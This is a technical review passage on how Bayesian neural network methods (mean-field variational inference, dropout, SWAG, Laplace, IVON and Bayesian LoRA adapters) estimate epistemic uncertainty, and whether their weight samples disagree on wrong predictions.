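The consequences can be severe when uncertainty guides decisions. In an experiment on a dataset about ship engines, networks with one hidden layer trained on five examples and then chose 50 more by highest variance. The mean-field network's final error was 0.94 with these examples and 0.15 with randomly chosen ones. With exact inference in a very wide network of the same kind, choosing by variance instead of at random reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04. The mean-field network never chose examples from several clusters near the centre of the data.

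Trippe and Turner found that the network can also stop using most of its hidden units. In a network with 50 hidden units trained on house prices, 39 had output weights tightly concentrated around zero. The weights leading into those units no longer affected the predictions, so they returned to the prior, where they add nothing to the divergence. Switching off a unit therefore requires a narrow distribution for its one output weight but removes the divergence from all its incoming weights.

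With little data, these output weights should have wide distributions rather than narrow ones around zero. Most of the incoming weights do have wide distributions, so a high average weight variance would make the predictions seem more uncertain than they are.

A more flexible distribution, which allowed correlations between weights within each layer, gave worse predictions than the mean-field approximation on five of six small datasets and similar ones on the sixth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the correlated version lacked a technique that makes training less noisy.

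Coker and colleagues describe the opposite failure. They prove that if a mean-field network has an odd activation function, such as tanh, and a Gaussian likelihood, its predictions converge to those of the prior as its width approaches infinity. In that limit, the data have no effect on the predictions, which remain as uncertain as they were before training. At the optimum, the divergence from the prior stays below a fixed bound at any width. In a network with one hidden layer of M units, this keeps the magnitude of the average output below a constant multiple of 1/√M.

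Such a network would make many errors, but low epistemic uncertainty would not be why they were missed. The result also does not extend to ReLU networks in general, and its bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size. Coker and colleagues prove only that, for classification with a logistic likelihood, the output means and variances return to their prior values. In their experiments, ReLU networks also fitted the data worse as they became wider, though not always because they approached the prior.

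### Does depth remove the restriction?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the mean-field approximation matters much less in deep networks, because several layers of independent weights can act like one layer of correlated weights. If we replace the two weights in the earlier example with products, w₁ = ab₁ and w₂ = ab₂, where a, b₁ and b₂ are independent and have mean 1, noise in a moves both products together. If a has variance 0.95 and each b has variance 0.0256, the products have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, as in the exact posterior.

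"Liberty or Depth" (Farquhar et al., 2020) proves that in a mean-field network with three layers of weights and no activation functions, any two entries of the combined weight matrix can be correlated. It also proves that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any distribution of predictions for a regression task as closely as desired, given enough units and some smoothness conditions. Foong and colleagues prove a similar result for the mean and variance of the predictions.

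The disagreement is about whether training finds these solutions. Foong and colleagues trained mean-field networks with up to four hidden layers on their two clusters. The standard deviation of the predictions was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started from a fit with nearly the right uncertainty between the clusters, further training on the variational objective removed it, so the objective was at least part of the cause.

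Farquhar and colleagues reply that these were small regression problems and that the theorem weakens quickly as the number of input features grows. With ten features, the variance between the clusters could be up to 1,024 times the average at the edges. The theorem also applies to individual logits, not to the choice of class. They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of networks with about 1,000 weights on a small classification task. The extra error from ignoring correlations between weights was large with one hidden layer but fell rapidly with depth. They started the sampler at a mean-field solution and kept only the dominant basin, so the test shows that some basins suit a mean-field approximation, but not that most do.

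Their evidence from large networks is mixed. On ImageNet, SWAG with independent weights was about as accurate as SWAG with some correlations between weights, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about twice as large (0.046 against 0.020 for one network and 0.057 against 0.028 for another). In a comparison of two variational methods, the one with independent weights was better calibrated, with an error of 0.029 against 0.080. None of these figures measures disagreement on wrong predictions. Depth makes a good mean-field fit possible, but for wrong predictions, the case that matters most here, the evidence that ordinary training finds one is still weak.

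### Wider weights with less uncertain predictions

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, found that weight distributions became wider with more training data while predictions became less uncertain. They trained graph neural networks, which process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used random weights only in the output layer. On data about how substances divide between oil-like and watery liquids, the mean standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Five other datasets showed the same pattern.

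The explanation lies in the features that the output layer receives. If feature i has the value zᵢ and its weight has standard deviation σᵢ, the variance of the output is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

Suppose a network has two features, both equal to 1, and each feature's weight has a standard deviation of 0.05. The output then has a standard deviation of 0.071. If training changes the features to 1.4 and 0.1, and the standard deviations of their weights to 0.02 and 0.20, the mean standard deviation of the weights more than doubles, to 0.11. But the standard deviation of the output falls to 0.034, because the larger feature is now multiplied by the weight with the smaller standard deviation. Choi and colleagues found that their networks shifted towards this kind of pairing as the amount of data grew.

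Reducing the factor β made the weight distributions narrower, especially in networks with more data, but hardly changed the uncertainty of the predictions. Narrower priors also reduced the weight noise, but they made the predictions more uncertain because the large features no longer lined up with the precise weights. In these networks, the rest of the network could therefore easily offset the direct effect of weight noise.

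The study covers regression. The layers that compute the features had fixed weights after training, so the estimates leave out any uncertainty about those layers. Networks with random weights throughout may behave differently. The result also does not show that the low uncertainty was justified on individual wrong predictions.

### Training without the divergence term

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, go further and train with no penalty for diverging from the prior. Weight noise can remain even then. A single set of weights with the lowest training loss is an optimal solution, but in a model with more weights than training examples, many distributions are equally good, and the starting point determines which of them gradient descent reaches.

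Wenger and colleagues prove that, for linear models with a suitable Gaussian distribution over the weights, training that starts from the prior leads to the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the data perfectly. The variance of the predictions falls to zero at the training inputs but keeps its initial value in directions that the data do not constrain. The proof covers regression and, under further conditions, binary classification of linearly separable data.

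Without the divergence term, whether any uncertainty survives training can depend on whether the method can learn correlations between weights. For example, suppose a linear model has two independent weights, each with an initial variance of 1, and a single training input, (1, −1). If the method can learn correlations, training removes the noise along (1, −1) and leaves a variance of 1 along (1, 1). If the weights must remain independent, the output variance at the training input is σ₁² + σ₂², so training can bring it to zero only by removing all the noise from both weights.

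In this approach, no step after initialization widens the weight distribution in directions the data don't constrain. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.0001, predictions that depend on those directions will also have almost no spread. In a linear model, the prediction for any new input that is a linear combination of training inputs has zero variance, even if that prediction is wrong.

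In tests on image classification, the method was competitive in accuracy, likelihood and calibration. On corrupted images, it had better likelihood and calibration than deep ensembles. The networks had random weights only in their first and last layers. Wenger and colleagues did not report how often the weight samples agreed on a wrong answer, so the tests do not show whether the method reduces undetected errors.

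### When do narrow weights mean low epistemic uncertainty?

For small, independent noise in any layer, the variance of a logit difference z is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[z] \;\approx\; \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2$$

Narrow weight distributions lead to low epistemic uncertainty when this whole sum is small compared with the square of the average logit difference. The sum depends on the number of weights as well as their width. Suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 and changes z at a rate of 0.1. With 100 such weights, z has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the samples are nearly identical. With a million, z has a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to change many close decisions.

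The sum also differs from one input to another. A network can have enough noise to make weight samples disagree near a decision boundary but too little to do so on an unfamiliar input that depends on a poorly constrained combination of weights. Low variance is correct if the data determine the answer, and weights with wide distributions add little or no variance if they belong to unused units or multiply features close to zero. The average weight variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular error will go undetected. The variance of the logit differences for that input across weight samples is more informative.

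## What sets the amount of noise in dropout, SWAG, Laplace and IVON?

The drop rate sets the amount of noise in dropout. In SWAG, the noise depends on how far the weights move during the last part of training. In Laplace and IVON, it depends on the curvature of the training loss, the amount of data, and a prior or weight-decay setting. With ordinary settings, any of the four methods can leave a confident prediction almost unchanged from one weight sample to the next.

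| Method | Variance | Settings that control it | Does the formula contain the number of training examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Output: r/(1−r) × Σcᵢ² | Drop rate r | No |
| SWAG | Weight: its variance across snapshots | Learning rate, momentum, choice of snapshots | No |
| Laplace | Weight: 1/(Nh + τ) | Prior precision τ, choice of layers | Yes, as N |
| IVON | Weight: 1/(λ(h + δ)) | Effective data size λ, weight decay δ, starting value of h | Yes, if λ = N |

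Here cᵢ is one hidden unit's contribution to the output, and h is the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply the loss rises when a weight moves away from its best value. The Laplace formula is for a version that treats weights as independent.

### Dropout

Consider the last layer of a two-class network, where hidden unit i adds cᵢ (its output times its weight) to the logit difference z. Dropout removes each unit with probability r and divides the remaining contributions by 1 − r, which keeps the average unchanged. If mᵢ is 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that drops out, then

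$$z = \sum_i \frac{m_i c_i}{1-r}$$

Each mᵢ has mean 1 − r and variance r(1 − r), and the units drop out independently, so

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_i c_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[z] = \frac{r(1-r)}{(1-r)^2}\sum_i c_i^2 = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2$$

Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of the wrong class. The average difference is 10 and the squared contributions sum to 1, so the standard deviation is 0.33 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 1.0 at a rate of 0.5. Even at the higher rate, mutual information is only about 0.00004 nats. No sample can give the correct class the higher logit here, because every unit adds to the difference in favour of the wrong one.

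Dropout produces more noise when units disagree. If 550 units add 0.1 for the wrong class and 450 subtract 0.1, the average is still 10, but the squared contributions sum to 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is then 3.2, and slightly fewer than one sample in a thousand changes the predicted class. Relative noise is lower in wide layers whose units agree. If n units contribute equally, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √(r/((1 − r)n)), where r is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.5, it falls from 10% with 100 units to 1% with 10,000.

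The number of training examples does not appear in the formula for dropout's noise. If two networks have the same weights and drop rate, dropout gives them the same noise, even if one learned from a hundred examples and the other from a million. Practitioners often fix the drop rate in advance, and training then affects the noise only by changing the contributions. Some versions of dropout learn the drop rate from the data instead.

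The formula also has no term for an input's distance from the training data, so an unfamiliar input gets more dropout noise only if it happens to produce larger contributions. The calculation is exact for one linear layer. Noise from dropout in earlier layers passes through the activation functions, so its size is harder to predict.

### Dropout where there are no training data

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tests whether dropout noise grows in gaps between training points. The training data were 15, 50 or 150 points from wavy one-dimensional curves, with none from the middle of the range. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15. The paper compares it with a Gaussian process, which puts a distribution directly on functions, and a Bayesian network with carefully sampled weights.

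The uncertainty of both comparison methods grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's variance stayed roughly constant and was sometimes lower in the gap than near the training points. Noisier training data increased the dropout variance by a similar amount everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than outside.

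Retraining from other random starts changed the fitted curve but not this pattern. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks from several starts, however, uncertainty grew in the gap because the networks differed most where they had no data. Combining the networks without dropout gave a profile even closer to the two Bayesian methods, so the useful disagreement came from retraining.

These experiments used small regression problems and one drop rate, so they don't show how often dropout misses errors in image classification. But their results agree with the formula, which doesn't imply that the noise should grow in a gap in the training data.

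An older study found the same weakness in a classifier. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) trained a dropout network on MNIST digits. They also trained an autoencoder to compress each image into two numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They then reconstructed an image from every point on the two-dimensional map, which showed where the dropout samples disagreed.

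Mutual information was a reasonable measure of uncertainty near the training digits. Farther away, the map had "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the dropout samples gave the same confident prediction. For example, the network classified one shapeless image as a "2". A small ensemble of dropout networks trained from different initializations filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal concluded that a single dropout network approximates the posterior only near one solution.

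Smith and Gal's other experiment is more favourable to dropout. They slightly altered photographs of cats and dogs to make a network give wrong answers, then tested whether uncertainty could separate these from ordinary and noisy photographs. The network had dropout just before its last layer. Against an attack that alters the image in several steps, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73, while the entropy of the averaged prediction had 0.07. The attack made predictions more confident than usual, but the dropout samples still disagreed more than on ordinary photographs. Against a weaker one-step attack, mutual information reached only 0.56, and it was no better than chance when they counted only the attacks that changed the answer.

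### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, describe the SWAG procedure:

1. Train a network normally, then continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, which is the size of each training step.
2. Take a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, such as after each pass through the data.
3. Use the average of the snapshots as the centre of a Gaussian.
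4. Compute the variance of each weight across the snapshots, and keep the last K deviations from the running average.

The covariance of the Gaussian combines both records:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \frac{1}{K-1}\,DD^\top\right)$$

Σ_diag contains the separate variances, and the columns of D are the K deviations d₁, …, d_K. The factor of one half is there because both terms include the variance of each weight. If g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the weights, and sᵢ² is the variance of weight i across snapshots, the noise in the prediction is approximately

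$$\mathrm{Var}[z] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i g_i^2 s_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{2(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(g\cdot d_k)^2$$

The second sum measures how much the logit difference changed between snapshots. If every snapshot gave the same wrong answer with about the same margin, this sum is close to zero.

A single weight shows the effect of the learning rate η. Suppose the loss has curvature h in that weight, and the random choice of training examples adds noise of variance v to each gradient. After many steps, the weight moves around its best value with variance

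$$s^2 = \frac{\eta v}{h(2-\eta h)}$$

Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.23 when h = v = 1. Maddox and colleagues note that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also changes the scale of the noise.

SWAG gives almost no variance to a weight that doesn't affect the loss on any training example. Such a weight receives no gradient, so there is no gradient noise to move it, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, pulls it towards zero. Its true posterior is as wide as the prior, so if an unfamiliar input depends on that weight, the SWAG samples will agree when they should not.

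The number of snapshots also limits the noise in SWAG. The deviations can span only as many directions as there are snapshots, and Maddox and colleagues collected about 140 on CIFAR and 40 on ImageNet, for networks with millions of weights. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction. In the directions that training explored, they found that SWAG matched the shape of the loss well, while a version without the deviations had almost no variance.

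When Maddox and colleagues rescaled SWAG's covariance on CIFAR-100, factors of 0.5 (the standard value) and 0.25 gave the best likelihood, so more noise would not have improved the average prediction. If one theory held, SWAG's variance would be at least ten times too small. The theory gives the learning rate at which the movement of the weights would match the posterior, and for the networks in the study, that rate was at least ten times the rates people use in practice. However, Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions fail for these networks, partly because the loss still curves downwards in some directions at the end of training. They suggest choosing the learning rate by likelihood on validation data, which suits the average input but may not produce enough noise on the few confident errors.

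### Laplace

Practitioners can add the Laplace approximation to a network that somebody else has trained, as the conclusion of *Laplace Redux* (2021) emphasises. If the weights are treated as independent, and the prior is Gaussian with precision τ (one divided by its variance), a weight has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{Nh + \tau}$$

N is the number of training examples, so Nh is the curvature of the total loss. The full method inverts a matrix of curvatures, which also gives the correlations between weights. The table shows standard deviations for 50,000 training examples.

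| Curvature h of the average loss | Prior precision 1 | Prior precision 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The prior precision τ has a large effect only on the variance of weights that the data do not determine. An unfamiliar input may depend mostly on such weights. Raising τ from 1 to 100 could then reduce the variance of that input's logit difference by a factor of up to 100, while predictions on ordinary inputs change little.

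Curvature also depends on the network's confidence. For an output weight in a two-class network, a training example with predicted probability p and a feature value of 1 adds p(1 − p) to Nh. At τ = 1, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.015 if p is 0.9 on all 50,000 examples, and 0.14 if further training raises p to 0.999. A network that fits its training data very confidently therefore gets wider Laplace noise, although its logits are also larger.

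Many users apply Laplace only to the last layer to save computation. The estimate then leaves out uncertainty about the layers that compute the features, as in the molecule networks of Choi and colleagues. If those layers turn a photograph of an airplane into the same features as a typical automobile, the predictions from the last layer's sampled weights vary no more for the airplane than for the automobile.

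Published comparisons suggest that last-layer noise changes little. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test loss on CIFAR-10 of 0.284 with last-layer Laplace and 0.288 with ordinary training. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.869 with Laplace and 0.867 without it. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and found losses of 0.303 with Laplace and 0.308 without it, but Laplace was slightly worse at detecting house numbers. A Laplace approximation that covered more layers made a larger difference in the SWAG study, where it cut the calibration error of one CIFAR-10 network from 0.048 to 0.009. The studies used different networks, so this is only a hint that the choice of layers explains the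 larger effect.

### IVON

The IVON algorithm in the paper by Shen and colleagues sets the standard deviation of each weight to

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}$$

and *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) gives the same formula. Here λ is the effective data size, h is a running estimate of the curvature and δ is the weight decay. The formula has the same form as the Laplace one, with λh in place of Nh and λδ in place of the prior precision.

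IVON estimates the curvature h by drawing weights from its current distribution and computing the gradient at those weights. If the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be positive for a weight above its mean and negative for one below it. IVON multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's signed distance from its mean, divides by σ² to get an estimate of h, and averages these estimates over many steps.

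Shen and colleagues usually set λ to the number of training examples. With h + δ = 0.01, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.045 for 50,000 examples (about the size of CIFAR-10) and 0.009 for 1.28 million (about the size of ImageNet). In the dropout example, where 100 units each had an output of 1 and a weight of 0.1, this noise gives the logit difference a standard deviation of 0.45 or 0.09 around its mean of 10. For 5% of the samples to give a different prediction, each weight would need a standard deviation of about 0.6, six times the weight itself. Noise in earlier layers would add to the variation in the logit difference.

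Shen and colleagues warn that a small λ makes training unstable, while too large a value leads to a "collapsed posterior that offers little benefits". Raising λ to stabilize training on a small dataset may therefore remove most of the disagreement between the sampled models' predictions.

The starting value of h also matters, because the running average changes slowly. Shen and colleagues typically give the old value a weight of 0.99999 at each step, so about 37% of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps. If h starts at 0.5 and the true curvature is 0.01, the estimate is still about 0.19 at that point. With λ = 50,000 and negligible weight decay, the standard deviation is then 0.010, compared with 0.045 for the true curvature.

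Accuracy may not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, raising the starting value from 0.5 to 5 lowered accuracy only from 92.7% to 92.3%, but increased the calibration error from 0.007 to 0.033. A starting value of 0.001 produced so much noise that the network's accuracy stayed at chance.

An earlier optimiser, Vadam, adds similar noise to Adam. *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) shows that the two algorithms differ by only a few lines, mainly because Vadam perturbs the weights before computing each gradient. Vadam estimates curvature by squaring the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Near the end of training, gradients from different examples largely cancel, so for a batch of 50 the square of the average can be about 50 times smaller than the average of the separate squares. With little weight decay, the standard deviations of the noise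 would then be about seven times larger. Shen and colleagues tried this estimate in IVON and obtained an accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.6% using their own. Poor curvature estimates can therefore produce too much noise as well as too little.

### Does IVON's noise improve the predictions?

A direct test of the noise's effect is to compare the average prediction over many weight samples with the prediction from the mean weights alone. Both come from the same training run, so any difference is due to the noise. The table shows results from Shen and colleagues with 64 samples. Lower is better in every column.

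| Data and network | Loss, mean weights | Loss, 64 samples | Calibration error, mean weights | Calibration error, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.284 | 0.912 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 1.584 | 1.550 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

The noise helped in all four cases. It reduced the loss by 29% on CIFAR-100 but only 2% on ImageNet, which fits the expectation that standard deviations shrink with more data. However, the networks also differed, and the gain on TinyImageNet was small too.

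Shen and colleagues give two further results in IVON's favour. On a small problem with a gap in the training data, its uncertainty grew in the gap, which other mean-field methods have had trouble achieving. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior that took a very large amount of compute to produce. The winning entry combined five separately trained IVON models, so part of its success may come from the separate training runs.

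*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to confident errors. It reports the highest coverage, or share of inputs accepted, that kept the error rate at or below 0.5%. For a network that answers questions about pictures, coverage was 2.4% with the mean weights and 10.5% with four IVON samples. Rescaling the mean network's logits gave 2.5%. The noise must therefore have lowered the confidence of some very confident errors relative to correct answers.

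On ImageNet, using four samples raised the share from 7.1% to 10.3%, but rescaling the logits raised it almost as much, to 10.2%. Over the full range of confidence, four samples ranked errors slightly worse than the mean weights did in both cases. The ranking is noisy with only four samples, and more might have done better. It used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show how well mutual information would have ranked errors.

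Singh and colleagues found smaller benefits. Averaging 64 samples reduced the loss on CIFAR-100 from 1.521 to 1.458, but the scores for detecting images from TinyImageNet were the same to three decimal places with and without noise. The variation between runs was also identical, which is odd because the predictions on CIFAR-100 had changed, so there may be a reporting error. IVON also had lower accuracy than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found, so its benefits evidently depend on the training set-up.

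In the most recent test, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues trained networks on synthetic tables to predict missing labels in new tables without further training. Setting λ to the number of training tables would shrink the weight noise towards zero, because the supply of synthetic tables is practically unlimited. Hülskamp and colleagues instead chose an effective data size that kept some noise.

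They then tested the networks on 30 real classification datasets. With 1,000 rows per table, averaging IVON samples beat the mean weights for all four network sizes, improving the log-likelihood by 2.5% for the smallest network and 0.2% for the largest. With 10,000 rows, far more than the roughly 1,000 in the training tables, averaging did not help at any size and gave slightly lower scores than the mean weights. Ensembles of separately trained networks improved on their average member by about 2% to 3% at both table sizes. IVON's variances reflect the curvature of the loss on the training tables, which may not accurately indicate how uncertain the network should be about tables ten times as long.

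## What happens when only part of a large pretrained model is made random?

When only part of a pretrained model is random, all weight samples have the same remaining weights, so they can disagree only as far as the random part can change the answer. These methods often improve calibration, but few papers check whether the samples disagree on wrong answers. Adding noise after training has helped detect failures in arithmetic and robot control, but has helped much less in factual recall.

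### Low-rank adapters

Large language models, which predict text piece by piece, have billions of weights. Users who adapt one to a task often leave these weights frozen and train a small addition, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix and h is the input to its layer, the output becomes

$$z = W_0h + BAh$$

The matrix A turns the n inputs into r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into m outputs. With m = n = 4,096 and r = 8, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

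In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) make only the matrix A random. Each entry of A has its own mean and standard deviation Ω, which training adjusts with the variational objective. Training also adjusts B, but each entry of B has a single value. Putting noise in both matrices makes early training fluctuate badly unless B's noise starts near zero. Keeping B deterministic avoids this and halves the extra memory.

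The variance of output j is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[z_j] = \sum_k\sum_i B_{jk}^2\,\Omega_{ki}^2\,h_i^2$$

Noise in A affects the output only through B, so with r = 8 it can move the 4,096 outputs in only eight directions, the same ones in which the adapter can move them. In every other direction the variance is zero, as if the pretrained weights were known exactly. The size of the output noise depends on B as well as Ω. The penalty for diverging from the prior applies only to A, so a small B can make the samples nearly identical even if the distributions in A are wide.

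### Can an error in the frozen weights survive every draw?

Suppose the frozen weights contribute 6 to the logit difference in favour of a wrong answer, and the adapter contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sample changes the answer only if it lies at least six standard deviations from the mean. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.004, and the mutual information is 0.002 nats. The adapter's standard deviation would have to be about 3.6 for 5% of the samples to change the answer.

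If the training examples cover such an error, fine-tuning can correct it by shifting the adapter's mean. Otherwise, neither the mean nor the noise is particularly likely to counteract the frozen weights.

This argument is an inference, because none of the experiments below separates mistakes the pretrained model already made from those that appeared during fine-tuning. The calculation also treats the network as one layer. In a real model, noise from early adapters may grow as it passes through many frozen layers.

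Two papers acknowledge the limitation without testing it. Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, writes that adapter noise does not correct overconfidence inherited from the frozen network. *BaLoRA* (2026) defines its epistemic component as uncertainty about the adapted parameters only.

### What is random in each method?

*C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the random part further by inserting an r × r matrix between B and A and making only that matrix random. At rank 8 it has 64 entries, compared with 32,768 in BLoB's A for a layer with 4,096 inputs. A small network sets the mean and variance of each entry from the input, so one question can receive more noise than another. Rahmati and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, but the usual formula would count disagreement between the samples as epistemic.

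*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random. It draws a small matrix for each (9 × 9 in the main experiments) and expands it to full size with some added noise. If training shrinks all this randomness to zero, the method becomes an ordinary adapter.

Doyle's method keeps dropout switched on inside the adapter. Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, instead train several adapters separately on the same frozen model.

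| Method | What varies between samples | What sets the variation | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | A | Learned variances | Accuracy, calibration error, loss |
| C-LoRA | Small matrix between B and A | A network that reads the input | Accuracy, calibration error, loss |
| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B | Learned distributions over two small matrices | Accuracy, calibration error, loss |
| BayesLoRA | Units inside the adapter | Fixed drop rate | Variance of probabilities, compared with error rate |
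| Adapter ensemble | A and B | Separate training runs | Mutual information on correct and wrong answers |

### Good calibration doesn't show that samples disagree on errors

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions about which noun completes a sentence. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning on the small version of the training set.

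| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 68.0% | 0.308 | 2.75 |
| Adapter with dropout | 66.7% | 0.295 | 2.54 |
| Ordinary adapter, rescaled logits | 67.0% | 0.128 | 0.68 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.79 |

Rescaling divides every logit by the same number. It uses one set of weights, so its mutual information is zero on every question, yet its loss is lower than Bayesian-LoRA's and close to BLoB's. A method can therefore remove most of the overconfidence without any disagreement between sampled weights, and we can't tell from these scores how much of BLoB's improvement came from such disagreement on errors.

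The dropout row is more informative. On a two-choice question, a correct answer has a loss of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so for the average loss to reach 2.54, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 6.2 nats. At that loss, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.002, and a prediction that confident can have a mutual information of at most 0.015 nats. The average loss varied by about 0.5 between training runs, but even 2.0 would mean very confident errors. Dropout in the adapter evidently left many mistakes that a mutual information threshold of 0.1 nats could not have flagged.

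Calibration can also worsen on unfamiliar subjects. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), C-LoRA had a calibration error of 0.065 on the school science questions it was trained for, but 0.303 on harder physics questions, where its accuracy was 40%. The samples may have agreed on the wrong answers or disagreed too little to offset their individual confidence, and calibration error doesn't distinguish these cases.

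Even a paper that reports mutual information may not show whether it is low on wrong predictions. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives one mean over the whole evaluation set, which could be the same whether the disagreement fell on errors or on correct answers.

### Adapter samples on wrong answers

Doyle fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ran each input 20 times with dropout in the adapter. The variance across runs was 0.00000 for two reviews from the training set. It was 0.00124 for a sentence about quarterly earnings exceeding expectations, which Doyle counts as a clear sign of uncertainty.

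The model gave that sentence only a 0.215 probability of being positive, although most readers would call it good news. The standard deviation between samples was 0.035, so a sample would have to lie eight standard deviations from the mean to change the answer. By the earlier approximation, mutual information is about 0.004 nats. The variance was far higher than on the training reviews but still close to zero.

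Across held-out reviews, variance had a rank correlation of 0.376 with errors, so it carried some information about them. Doyle didn't compare errors with correct answers of equal confidence, so lower confidence on the errors might explain the correlation.

Adapter dropout can have no effect on some inputs. If A turns an input into zeros, dropout has nothing to switch off, and the adapter adds no variance. For a layer with d inputs and an adapter of rank r, this happens in at least d − r directions. Doyle points out that a higher rank covers more directions but requires more computation.

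Adapter ensembles provide better evidence. Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and plotted mutual information separately for correct and wrong answers. Validation loss was lowest after three passes through the data. After six, the ensemble was more confident in its wrong answers, but almost all of those answers had high mutual information. The adapters had overfitted in different ways, so their disagreement exposed mistakes even though they shared all the frozen weights.

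When the same ensemble answered MMLU exam questions in science and mathematics, many of its errors had low mutual information. Balabanov and Linander connect this to the base model's weaker knowledge of those subjects, which fits the idea that adapters inherit gaps from the frozen weights. But these errors had high total uncertainty, so they were not confident errors. The results are histograms for one base model, with no count of errors below a threshold.

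### A posterior with equal variances

Noise can also be added to a model after training, or its effect estimated without drawing any weights. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, take the second route. They assume that every weight has the same variance σ² and that no two weights are correlated. If g is the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights, and Σ is their covariance, then

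$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \;\approx\; g^\top \Sigma\, g \;=\; \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass, and σ² doesn't affect rankings within one model. If an answer has several tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), p is their mean probability.

Assuming equal variances is crude, but estimating curvature requires training data, which developers of large language models rarely release. Substitute data can distort the estimate. In a test on newsgroup posts, curvature computed from one group of topics made the uncertainty too low on those same topics. Equal variances better preserved the ranking from the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the curvature estimates.

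Grünefeld and colleagues also compared their estimate with posteriors sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small artificial problems. For classification, rank correlations were between 0.44 and 0.99. On one problem, the correlation fell for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. Another comparison used networks of up to about 100 million weights, but its reference was a mean-field posterior, which may itself be wrong. The language models had at least ten times as many weights, so the estimate's accuracy on them is extrapolated from smaller networks.

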